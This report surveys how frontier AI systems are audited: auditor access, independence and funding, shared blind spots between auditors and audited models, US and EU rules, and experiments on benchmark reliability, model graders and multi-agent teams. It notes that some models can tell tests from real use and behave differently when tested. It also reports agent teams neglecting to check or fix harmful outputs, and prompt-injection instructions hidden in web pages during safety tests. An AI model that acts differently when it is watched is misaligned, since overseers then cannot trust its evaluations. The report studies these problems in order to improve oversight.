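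A level 1 audit concentrates on one system's behaviour, so it would probably not have examined how the test environment was isolated. A company-wide audit could have, but the auditor might still have missed the configuration mistake, as the company's own engineers did.

### When a conclusion should lapse

Brundage and colleagues propose checking each part of a company at a rate that suits how fast it changes, because an audit can quickly go out of date. A company that passed in June could connect a test environment to the internet in July. Auditors would study governance and safety culture once or twice a year, and would review training runs, releases and serious incidents as they happened. Software would continuously monitor models in use, because their behaviour can change on any day.

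A certificate's conditions would include the model version, its safety settings and how customers access it. If one of these changed materially, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until an auditor had reviewed the change. Similarly, an aviation organisation whose activities no longer match its approval must apply for an amendment.

Nobody has agreed on how much an AI model's abilities must change before the change counts as "material" and should trigger a new review, though financial auditors have rough thresholds for how large an error matters. deVadoss's frozen-version rule needs no such threshold, but it requires constant re-auditing. The EU's Code of Practice has criteria for deciding that a new model is "similarly safe" to an old one, and other rules will need something comparable. Auditors also need a way to detect changes that a company does not report. An early project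 called stampr-AI does this by monitoring a model's "fingerprint" through its public interface.

### What the companies have offered

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from frontier developers' industry body, describes a narrower role for outsiders. They can repeat a company's tests, review its reasoning, apply their own methods or provide expertise it lacks. Their work complements internal safety processes but does not replace them. Developers choose the timing and depth of these assessments most likely to produce useful results, and give outsiders "only the minimum information necessary". The report describes the practices of the Forum's members and sets no standards.

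The companies have good reasons for caution, since their own staff know the systems best, qualified outsiders are scarce, and leaked weights or attack techniques could do real damage. According to the report, outsiders who repeat a test can find errors in how the company ran it, or find that small changes in wording alter the result. The report adds that a review of documents shows what a company intended but may miss what it does.

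"Minimum necessary" access is hard to accept if the developer decides what is necessary, because an auditor who receives only the documents a company considers relevant cannot tell what is missing. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own methods and widen their inquiry as problems emerge. They would protect secrets in other ways, for example by having auditors work on the company's premises or on company laptops. Companies already use "clean rooms" of this kind to show confidential records to a possible buyer. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors can.

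Software could also let an auditor test a model without seeing its weights, while hiding the auditor's questions from the company. OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

Some companies have since moved towards more access. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has begun working with "embedded evaluators", outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Such access could support at least a level 2 audit if the evaluators can publish what they find.

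### Who pays the auditor

Even an auditor with full access may have reasons to be lenient with a company. Assessors of frontier models are funded by a mix of philanthropy and payments from the developers. AEF-1, the first standard from a new forum of evaluation organisations, forbids payment that depends on the result. That rule is necessary but weak, because an auditor who reports serious problems may not get the next contract, or access to the next model. Brundage and colleagues compare this situation with financial auditing before the 2008 crisis, when auditors competed for contracts from the companies they examined and some audits became formalities.

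One remedy is to limit how much of an auditor's income may come from a single client, usually to 10 or 15 per cent in other fields. This is difficult with frontier developers because there are so few of them. A firm that audited only frontier developers would need at least seven clients paying similar fees to stay under 15 per cent. The limit might have to be higher, or auditors would have to take other work.

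The proposal would also bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, and require people moving between auditors and developers to wait before working on the other side. Many of the best-qualified people used to work for frontier developers and still hold shares that are hard to sell. They could help as subcontractors if they disclosed those shares.

A more thorough solution is to have someone other than the audited company pay. The money could come from insurers, a regulator's fund, a levy on the industry, or businesses that rely on the models. Insurers are attractive because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Brundage and colleagues do not choose between these options, since there is little evidence on how they work, but they require outside payment at level 3. Someone else could also choose the auditor. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has proposed a system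 for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, to keep companies from "evaluator shopping" for the most lenient one.

Auditors also need oversight. American financial auditors answer to a non-profit board that Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage argues for a similar board for AI that would pay better than a government agency and could fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation.

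AVERI, the research institute Brundage co-founded, shows how hard it is to separate auditors completely from AI developers. Its donors include philanthropic funds, an AI insurance company, and current and former employees of frontier developers, though none supplies most of its money. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered it free use of their models. AVERI plans a few pilot audits but does not intend to audit regularly, which limits the conflict of interest, and readers can judge that conflict for themselves from the published list of supporters.

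### An auditor with the same blind spots

Free use of a company's models may also weaken an auditor's independence. Auditors increasingly use AI to read logs and repeat tests, and AI from the company under audit may miss the same faults the company missed.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades this kind of dependence together with the more familiar kinds. The paper uses "substrate" to mean the components an AI system depends on, such as its model, tools, safety filters and host computers.

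| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's AI shares with the system | Who could secretly alter the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators | Nearly everything | The system itself |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Tools, filters or host, but not the same model version | The operator or provider |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the company pays | At most a cloud service | The provider, but only before it commits the records to a witnessed log |
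| 3 | A third party that appoints and pays the auditor | No trained component, or the auditor uses a fixed-rule check that anyone can repeat | Only someone who can defeat the secure hardware |

An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. For example, a regulator's auditor who used the company's own model to read its ordinary logs would get 3, 0 and 1, so the overall grade would be 0. If a company will not disclose which components it uses, the second grade can be no higher than 1. The second grade applies only to AI tools, because a person who repeats a check by hand shares no model with the system.

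The reasoning for the second column is mathematical. Suppose the system and the auditor's AI each miss a proportion *p* of faults, and their misses have a correlation ρ. The chance that both miss a fault is then:

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

If the system and its auditor each miss 10 per cent of faults and their misses are unrelated, both miss the same fault 1 per cent of the time. If their misses have a correlation of 0.44, this rises to about 5 per cent. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that 90 per cent of the misses have a common cause when both use the same model family, which raises it to about 9 per cent. Of 100 faults the system misses, an auditor whose misses are unrelated would therefore catch about 90, one with a correlation of 0.44 about 50, and one from the same model family about ten.

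Adding more AI auditors does not help much, because the correction for related outputs applies to them too. At a correlation of 0.44, even a large number of them is worth little more than two independent auditors. That correlation comes from an earlier experiment in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth about two independent judges. Those judges were scoring AI-written text, so the correlation in an audit could be different.

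Ghanem and Al-Bander then calculated how well different audits would work on an AI agent that checks invoices. For each audit, they estimated the chance that the auditor would both catch and report the type of fault that the audit was worst at finding. The chance was 8.9 per cent for an outside firm using AI from the agent's own model family, and 51.6 per cent for an internal team with different AI and tamper-evident records. A regulator's auditor relying on ordinary logs had no chance of catching some faults, because an operator could have erased the traces.

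These figures are calculated from assumptions, not measurements. They assume, for example, that an internal team reports 60 per cent of the faults it finds and an outside firm 90 per cent. But the outside firm would do better only if the internal team's reporting rate fell to about 10 per cent. That could happen if a finding threatened an important release, though for routine faults the argument for different AI seems strong.

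The overall grade can mislead. The internal team gets a 1, below the protocol's suggested minimum of 2 for high-risk systems, yet in the model it outperforms an audit with 2 on every scale. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish all three grades. They also want each important record to state what it covers, because a log can be incomplete even if nobody has tampered with it. They give notified bodies under European law the top grade for control, which seems generous because the provider chooses its notified body and pays the fees.

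The protocol complements the AI Assurance Levels, which mainly describe how much the auditor sees. A level 2 audit could still get a 0 for independence if the auditor's staff analysed the evidence with the developer's own model. Using a rival's model would be a simple improvement.

### What existing rules require

Europe's Code of Practice for general-purpose models comes closest to requiring outside audits. Companies that sign it must have independent outsiders evaluate their models, including after release, unless they cannot find qualified evaluators. Because so few are available, this exception could let many companies avoid outside evaluation. Signing is voluntary but makes it easier to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. Brundage and colleagues note that by January 2026 many developers had signed, but Meta and the Chinese companies had not.

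California relies more on disclosure. Under its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, companies design their own ways of managing risk and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies can verify what they say. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) presents this as a way to gather evidence before lawmakers commit to stricter rules. The approach suits a field that changes quickly, but it works only if the state has people who can check the claims. California is still deciding how detailed the companies' plans must be and how to sort incident reports by urgency. New York's RAISE Act and a law in Illinois take a similar approach.

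All such rules have to define a frontier developer. Brundage and colleagues would include any company whose models are less than a year behind the best. Legislators often prefer a threshold based on computing power, which is easier to administer. Early rules counted the computing power used in a model's initial training, but developers now also improve models through later training and by letting them compute for longer before answering. A threshold based on initial training alone could miss some very capable models.

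### Who would license auditors and block models

The United States has no federal equivalent. The main proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced on 23 July 2026. It would require independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). OpenAI supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Germer (2026) objects in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight will begin too late unless companies keep records as events happen and the verification is truly independent. Ghanem and Al-Bander's third scale covers the same concern.

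In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares it with the FRONTIER Act. At the end of November, Amodei published an outline that differs from both. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) summarises that outline. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) covers a separate House bill from July.

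| Proposal | Who may evaluate | Who could block a model |
|---|---|---|
| House bills, July 2026 | Evaluators who meet standards and hold a licence (FRONTIER Act) | The government (the separate "kill switch" bill) |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Evaluators who register and certify themselves | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks it to |
| Amodei's outline, November 2026 | Government agencies, or organisations they license | The government, under a defined procedure; this covers internal training and use as well as release |

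Under Anthropic's draft bill, developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Hashim quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock, who expects auditors would then compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit. The Commerce Department could never set standards for auditors. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill would also override state laws on frontier AI, so only Congress could tighten the rules later.

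The draft makes it hard to block a model. The government would have to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Break-ins like those of the summer would probably fall well below both thresholds, so officials would have to argue from what the model might do next. The court would owe no deference to the evaluators or the department, and would have to consider the harm a block would do to the developer and its users. A court is a reasonable protection against a government that wants to punish a particular company, but the draft does not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

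Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and AI that automates AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise its wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

### Amodei's outline and the charge of regulatory capture

Amodei rejects a pause in AI development but wants legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself without people, and control over the speed of progress across the industry. According to Stanton, a company would assess the risks each time it began training a frontier model or started using one internally. Unlike checks tied to a sale, this assessment would come before the kind of testing in which the summer's break-ins happened, but it would still have to cover how securely the company runs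 that testing.

Axios (2026) reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", which means that rules end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. Audits can have this effect because a $1 million audit is a small expense for Anthropic but a large one for a new competitor, and because established companies usually have more influence over what the auditors check. A limit on the speed of progress could also protect whoever is ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out in September that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and questioned whether the industry should police itself.

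The outline is mixed evidence for the charge. It would let the government stop Anthropic's training, and it would require licensed evaluators, which the company's October draft would not have. Amodei also writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution". The October draft supports the charge better, because it would have let every large developer, including Anthropic, avoid a demanding auditor. How far a law based on the outline favoured Anthropic would depend on who licensed the evaluators, who paid them, who wrote their criteria, and whether smaller developers had lighter duties.

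None of this is close to becoming law. Stanton reports that federal legislation had largely stalled by the end of November. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority, but any bill pending from the current Congress will have to be reintroduced. Stanton interviewed one political scientist who expects the president to veto whatever passes and another who thinks some Republicans may now be willing to cooperate.

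## Experiments on whether tests can be relied on

An independent auditor with full access can still reach the wrong conclusion if the test is poor. Several recent experiments examine the tests themselves. Most use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

### Asking the same question again

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 language models 544 easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants that have different names, wording or layout. Each model answered every question six times, without tools. From these answers the researchers, who all work at Google, estimated how each model would do if it tried each of the four questions in a family four times, for a total of 16 tries.

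| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on a single try | 97.8% | 95.6% | 91.2% |
| Right at least once in 16 tries | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Right on all 16 tries | 92.4% | 80.5% | 63.0% |

The five best models scored 96 to 98 per cent on a single try but averaged 86 per cent when all 16 answers had to be right. Kelly and colleagues use "ceiling" for what a model can do at least once and "floor" for what it does every time.

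The claim determines which of these figures an auditor needs. To rule out that a model can help with a cyberattack, the auditor needs the ceiling, because an attacker can keep trying until something works. If the provider claims that its hiring program reads employment dates reliably, the auditor needs the floor, because the program ranks each job applicant only once. For a requirement stated as a rate, such as leaks in at most 0.5 per cent of outputs, the auditor needs the single-try figure.

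The share of families in which a model gets all 16 answers right can't be calculated from its single-try score alone. Gemini 4 Neon was right 96.8 per cent of the time on single tries. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have got all 16 answers right in about 59 per cent of families. The actual figure was 85.8 per cent, because its errors were concentrated on particular questions.

On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions that it got right only sometimes. Repeating a question reveals inconsistent answers, and rewording it reveals other faults. When one of the 12 best models failed anywhere in a family of four questions, it usually failed on only one of them. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant and rarely on the other three. A standard should therefore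 require testers to both repeat and reword questions. For the hiring program, the tester could submit each résumé several times, then change the layout and the order of the jobs.

Test results also depend on the program's settings. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got all 16 answers right in 67.6 per cent of families when it could reason at length, but in only 35.3 per cent at its low-effort setting. A provider that tests its program at the high setting but sells it at the low-effort one has in effect tested a different product from the one its customers use.

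Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the 86 per cent is not a failure rate for everyday work. It is also unclear whether people would do better. Human volunteers got 9 per cent of the original questions wrong, but they answered each one only once, not 16 times. A tired recruiter's worst answers might well be worse than those of the best models.

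### Three institutes test one model

In November 2024, government AI institutes from the United States, Britain and Singapore, all members of a new international network of such institutes, tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to see whether they would get the same results. The model is old now, but the reasons their results differed still apply.

On a set of school mathematics problems, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. The model still scored only 89.9 per cent in Singapore's first results, compared with 94.8 in Britain's and 96.4 in the United States'. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reports that the teams compared their code and logs and traced the gap to differences in how their software picked the final answer out of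 the text and how long they let the model write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2.

The second test used reading-comprehension questions, some of them unanswerable, and here the institutes deliberately wrote different instructions.

| Institute | Instructions | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Basic, with no examples | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| Singapore | Basic, with four examples | 77.5 |
| United States | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

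With a pass mark of 80, the model would have passed in the United States and failed in the other two countries. The small margins of error don't reflect this because they leave out the effect of the tester's choices. A standard could fix the instructions, the length limit and the method of extracting answers. This would make results easier to compare, but it may also lock in instructions that suit one company's model better than another's. Alternatively, a standard could require testers to vary the set-up and report the spread. The three institutes found this useful, and Bisconti and Galisai propose something similar.

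The network's third exercise examined which testing choices affect the results. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) announced the first findings in July 2025. One part of the exercise tested the hacking skills of AI agents, which are models that plan and use tools by themselves. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office started with common settings for two models and two benchmarks, then changed one setting at a time. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewording the agents' instructions or removing one of their tools made no significant difference. Raising the randomness of the output worsened one model's results but not the other's. The choice of benchmark affected the results far more than any setting did.

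Doubling the limit on how much the agents could write also made almost no difference, although such a limit had helped cause the disagreement in 2024. The lower limit, 2.5 million tokens (short chunks of text), was probably already high enough. Testers therefore need to find the point beyond which a higher limit stops helping, and that point may change with each new model.

On the easier benchmark, one agent had mixed results on 45 of the 79 tasks, solving them on some attempts and failing on others. The other agent had mixed results on 39. A single attempt would have been weak evidence of whether either agent could do those tasks. The uncertainty in the overall success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so for those models ten attempts gave hardly more certainty than five.

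Individual results can change between runs even when the average stays steady. In the network's second exercise, which tested safety in ten languages, repeated runs in English and Japanese gave similar overall results, and the institutes decided to analyse just one run. That is reasonable if the auditor wants to know the overall rate. One run would not be enough to audit a hiring program, because an applicant who ranked 5th in one run and 50th in the next would have a grievance.

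Bugs in the test environment can also make results unreliable. *International joint testing exercise*, a summary from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that in the hacking tests, agents ran into bugs in their virtual computers on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed. The tasks could still be solved by other means, but the bugs may have lowered the scores. In a test for dangerous abilities, a score that is too low makes the model look safer than it is. Auditors therefore need to read the records of failed attempts before they treat a low score as evidence that a model is safe.

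### When a model marks the answers

People cannot read every answer in a large test, so testers often use another language model to grade them. In its second and third exercises, the network checked how well this works.

The second exercise, in February 2025, used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts to test whether two models would help with crimes, invasions of privacy and similar harms. The automated grades looked fairly consistent across languages, but speakers of those languages who read the answers found discrepancies in several, especially Telugu and Farsi, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Some answers opened with a warning but then gave part of the harmful instructions. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*,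 concluded that people still have to check such subtle cases.

Model graders did worse in the third exercise, although the two sets of results are not directly comparable. Two models and a group of people graded the same transcripts of agents handling tasks that involved fraud or sensitive information. Depending on the language, one model disagreed with the people in 15 to 36 per cent of cases about whether the agent had passed, and the other disagreed in 23 to 41 per cent. UK AISI gives averages of about 23 and 28 per cent.

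The automated graders made some basic mistakes. They classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. In another case, a grader recognised that an agent had begun a harmful task but still recorded an "outright refusal". Other disagreements were about how much compliance counts as a failure. When an agent started on a malicious request and then stopped to ask a question, the human graders failed it for partly complying, while some of the automated graders passed it because it had not finished the task.

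The direction of the errors matters as much as their number. Suppose an agent behaves safely in 50 of 100 tasks, and the grader is wrong about 23 of them. If all 23 errors are lenient, the agent's reported pass rate is 73 per cent. If the errors split almost evenly, the reported rate is about right, but nearly a quarter of individual verdicts are still wrong. In most languages the graders were too lenient, though in Mandarin Chinese both were stricter than the people. A tester should therefore report wrongly passed and wrongly failed cases separately.

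Automated grading is easier when each question has one short answer. Kelly and colleagues used a Gemini model as their grader and had a Claude model review the answers it had marked wrong. Claude flagged only 3 per cent of them as possibly right. This check could not reveal wrong answers that the grader had accepted, and the reviewing model may make the same mistakes as the grader. Still, a grader is unlikely to make mistakes when comparing "four mugs" with the number four. In the hiring program, an automated grader could probably check whether the program copied a date correctly, but it would be much harder to judge whether the program's written reason for rejecting someone is discriminatory.

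People are not a perfect reference either. In the second exercise, annotators sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. In the third, some tasks were ambiguous. For example, it was unclear whether it is unsafe for an agent to send personal data to a doctor without making it anonymous. The people and the graders need an agreed answer to such questions before the test begins. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) includes a checklist for researchers to report whether people graded at least a sample in every language and whether the researchers allowed for disagreement among them. The checklist also covers the human graders' language skills, expertise, pay and conflicts of interest.

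### Whether a test measures what it names

Laboratories can agree perfectly on a test's score even if the test is a poor measure of what it is supposed to measure. The extent to which a test measures what it is supposed to is called construct validity. Suppose the software company advertises that its program "identifies suitable warehouse workers", based on a test in which the program agreed with past recruiters 92 per cent of the time. The test measures how closely the program imitates those recruiters. If they overlooked good older applicants, a program that also overlooks them will score higher than one that doesn't.

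NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the same international network under its new name, recommends that testers define the quality precisely, state what the test leaves out, and measure the quality's components separately. For warehouse work, the components might be a forklift licence, relevant experience and availability for night shifts. Testers should also explain how the test tasks relate to the real job and compare the program with a baseline, such as experienced recruiters.

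Even when suitability is well defined, the choice of measure can change the result. According to the guidance, one employer may mainly want to avoid missing strong candidates, and another to avoid interviewing weak ones.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants shortlisted | 200 | 60 |
| Strong applicants among them | 90 | 54 |
| Share of all strong applicants found | 90% | 54% |
| Share of the shortlist that is strong | 45% | 90% |

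Both providers can advertise "90 per cent", although program B rejects nearly half of the strong applicants.

The third exercise shows how a safety test can measure something other than safety. In one group of tasks, the agent received a harmless but incomplete request. An agent that could not work its tools failed the test, just like one that leaked private information. Such technical failures affected about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks in English. An agent could therefore improve its safety score by becoming more competent, without becoming more careful. The test could also make agents look safer than they were. Testers had hidden malicious instructions in web pages and profiles, and the agents sometimes copied them as ordinary text. That counted as resisting the attack, but a more realistic attack might have worked.

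Good test questions are hard to write. Kelly and colleagues began with 315 complete families of questions and dropped 64 because fewer than three of four people could answer the original question. They then removed 115 of the remaining 251 (46 per cent) for faults such as ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers or variants that changed the task. A standard could require testers to run a similar check and publish how many questions they rejected.

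Exams written for people are a further problem because, in the same study, the kinds of question that people found hard tended to be easy for models, and vice versa. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models did poorly at counting objects and reading text in pictures. An employer can reasonably assume that a person who passes a difficult exam in employment law can also read a certificate, but a hiring program might pass the exam and still misread the expiry date on a scanned forklift licence.

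A model's training data may also have included the test questions, in which case the score partly measures memorisation. NIST has started an evaluation programme that uses test data the models were not trained on, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

Some models can tell a test from real use and may behave differently when tested, so good behaviour before sale is weaker evidence of good behaviour in use until monitoring confirms it.

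### Safe agents in an unsafe team

Companies increasingly build products from several AI agents that divide the work, which raises the question of whether the whole product is safe if each agent passes its own test. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. They did this with five Claude models, usually running each arrangement about 30 times.

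In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95 per cent meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Discharging the other 73 cost $500 each, which brought the average to $1,445. The agents knew both goals and had to choose how far to sacrifice one for the other.

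With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's software caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's, but with Sonnet 4.6 the gap was about one point. On the second task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. So an auditor cannot predict a team's behaviour from a test of one agent, or even from a test of the same team on another task.

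Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the job. They were less likely than a single agent to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to fix the problem when they did notice. Across the five models, the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task averaged 24 points, and it fell to 4 after accounting for these three behaviours. This evidence is good but not conclusive. The model that labelled the behaviours had access to each program's performance, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation. The explanation also fitted the news task less well.

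Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. The best remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent with authority to change any part of the program. An auditor who checked only procedures might have approved the team that used peer review.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent acting for several people with a separate agent for each person, when those people shared something scarce. It used 77 scenarios across four settings. In one setting, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic. An agent succeeded if it booked the urgent patient in time and found a new appointment for whoever had to move.

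| Model and situation | One agent for everyone | One agent per patient |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol, all the facts in one call | 96.8% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, facts spread over several calls | 92.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, all the facts in one call | 83.3% | 71.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, facts spread over several calls | 84.6% | 70.2% |

A tester who supplied all the facts at once would have found little wrong with the GPT team. Missing information explained only some of the failures. In 80 per cent of the cases that the Opus 5 team missed when the facts were spread out, at least one agent had all the facts by the end, but the patient still had no timely appointment.

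In another setting, where researchers' agents shared a computing budget, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent as teams grew from four agents to sixteen. A successful test with four agents would therefore be poor evidence of how sixteen would behave.

Added instructions could undo much of the damage. With three more rules, such as booking the appointment before ending the call, the Opus 5 clinic team's overall success rate rose from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, compared with 84.3 for the single agent. The remedies differed between settings, so it would be hard for a standard to prescribe one for every product. But if a few sentences of instructions can change the result by nearly 25 points, they are part of the product that the auditor examines, and editing them changes the product.

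Both studies used artificial tasks, and Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so the size of the gaps may not carry over to other products. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a product is safe because its parts are. Suppose the hiring program becomes a team, with one agent reading résumés, another checking qualifications and a third ranking the applicants. Each agent might pass its own test while older applicants disappear from the final list, because no agent is assigned to check the whole list. The standard should require a test of the complete team, with the number of agents and the instructions that customers will use. The provider should also check whether moving from one agent to several counts as a substantial modification.

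### What official guidance asks testers to report

Official guidance on these matters is recent and mostly voluntary. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published draft practices for benchmark tests and invited comments until 31 March 2026. NIST writes in the announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". The international network reached what NIST (2026) calls a preliminary consensus after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. In July 2026 the network published the NAAIMES guidance, which builds on NIST's draft and is mainly for outside evaluators. The examples in this table apply this guidance to the hiring program.

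| What the tester should record or report | Example |
|---|---|
| The purpose of the test, what it measures and what it leaves out | Matching résumés to warehouse jobs, but not to management jobs |
| The model version, the company hosting it, the settings, and whether safeguards were on | The same reasoning effort that customers will get |
| Each change to the instructions while preparing the test, and its effect | Twelve wordings tried and one kept |
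| The number of tries per question, and how the tester combined them | Five rankings of each résumé, with the average and the worst |
| How the automated grader compares with people | 300 explanations that recruiters also graded |
| The margin of error | A range for each accuracy figure |
| Any sign that the model recognised the test | A remark that the applicants seem to be invented |

The tester should also keep complete logs of the model's answers and the grading, and check them for cheating, such as the model finding the correct answers online.

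One rule covers the kind of tuning that separated the American and British reading scores. Testers may improve their instructions on some of the questions, but should calculate the final score on questions they did not look at while tuning. As a starting point, the guidance suggests using 70 to 80 per cent of the questions for tuning and 20 to 30 per cent for the final score. It describes failing to separate the two sets as one of the most common and serious mistakes. With a small benchmark, the split leaves few questions for the final score. A tester who has 200 résumés and keeps back 20 per cent has only 40 to score.

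NIST has also published a statistical method for estimating how well a model would do on similar questions outside the benchmark. In a trial with 22 models and three benchmarks, NIST found that the method could measure uncertainty more efficiently than existing approaches and could also estimate each question's difficulty. This would help an auditor tell whether a new model is better or was given an easier test.

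The network's guidance does not cover how to interpret results, so it sets no pass marks. It also leaves out tests of agents, though it refers testers to other documents on them and says many of its practices still apply. Companies that sign Europe's Code of Practice have firmer obligations. Their model evaluations must be reproducible and have both internal validity, meaning the result reflects the model and not a flaw in the test, and external validity, meaning the result holds in real conditions.

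External validity is the hardest of these to establish in a laboratory. The sepsis records were synthetic, the clinic's patients were invented, and the agents in the fraud tests used simulated tools, so these experiments can't show how often a product fails in use. To find out whether the hiring program's test results predict what happens to applicants, somebody has to compare those results with the supermarket's records.

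## Trial audits of real systems

Few people have published the results of assessing a whole AI system against written criteria. In March 2022, researchers at Oxford and Bologna published capAI, a procedure for checking a system against the first draft of the AI Act. It covered the system's life from design to retirement and produced an internal review, a datasheet for the planned EU database and an optional scorecard for customers. capAI never became an official standard. The final Act differs from the draft, for example by adding rules for general-purpose models, so a provider would have to revise capAI before using it. The later trials used other criteria.

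### Certifying an art installation

The most detailed trial concerns RIOT, a film installation that reads a viewer's face through a webcam and changes the film in response to the viewer's emotions. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) assessed its software with a catalogue that Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, published in 2023. The catalogue is a detailed questionnaire on fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. The assessor rates the risk under each heading and uses documents and test results to argue that the system meets the criteria.

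In the team's first attempt, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025), *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues in the Light*, found the catalogue well structured but slow to use. The team could record the original software's faults but not fix them, because nobody maintained it any more. For the second attempt, they built a copy from published descriptions, assessed it, improved it and assessed it again. They had time to assess only reliability and fairness, though other headings had the same "medium" risk rating.

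The copy chose among anger, fear, calm and surprise, and was right about 54 per cent of the time. The original documentation had reported accuracy but not confidence. Tests showed that the software's confidence in its answers was only about 27 per cent, when the lowest possible figure with four options is 25. Its entropy, which measures how evenly it spread probability across the options, was 1.38, close to the maximum of about 1.39. Nobody could compare its accuracy between groups of people, because the photographs had no labels for sex, race or age.

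Autischer and colleagues replaced the network of about 1,700 adjustable numbers with one of more than 300,000. They added a third collection of photographs and trained the network on altered copies that imitated poor lighting, blur and head coverings. They also used software to estimate each person's sex, race and age group.

| Measure | Before | After | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.9% | 68.2% | 60% |
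| Confidence | 27% | 78.7% | No number given |
| Gap in accuracy between women and men | Unknown | 3.6 points | No number given |
| Largest gap between racial groups | Unknown | 7.9 points | No number given |
| Accuracy for people aged 70 and over | Unknown | 45.6% | No number given |

Autischer and colleagues concluded that the new version met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness. They do not explain why 60 per cent accuracy is enough, or why a racial gap of 7.9 points is acceptable. The result for people over 70 was well below the general pass mark. They accepted it because they could find no more photographs of older people, who are not the installation's main audience, but said it would need fixing before the system could be certified for other uses. Another assessor could reasonably have failed the system, since a gallery's visitors can be any age.

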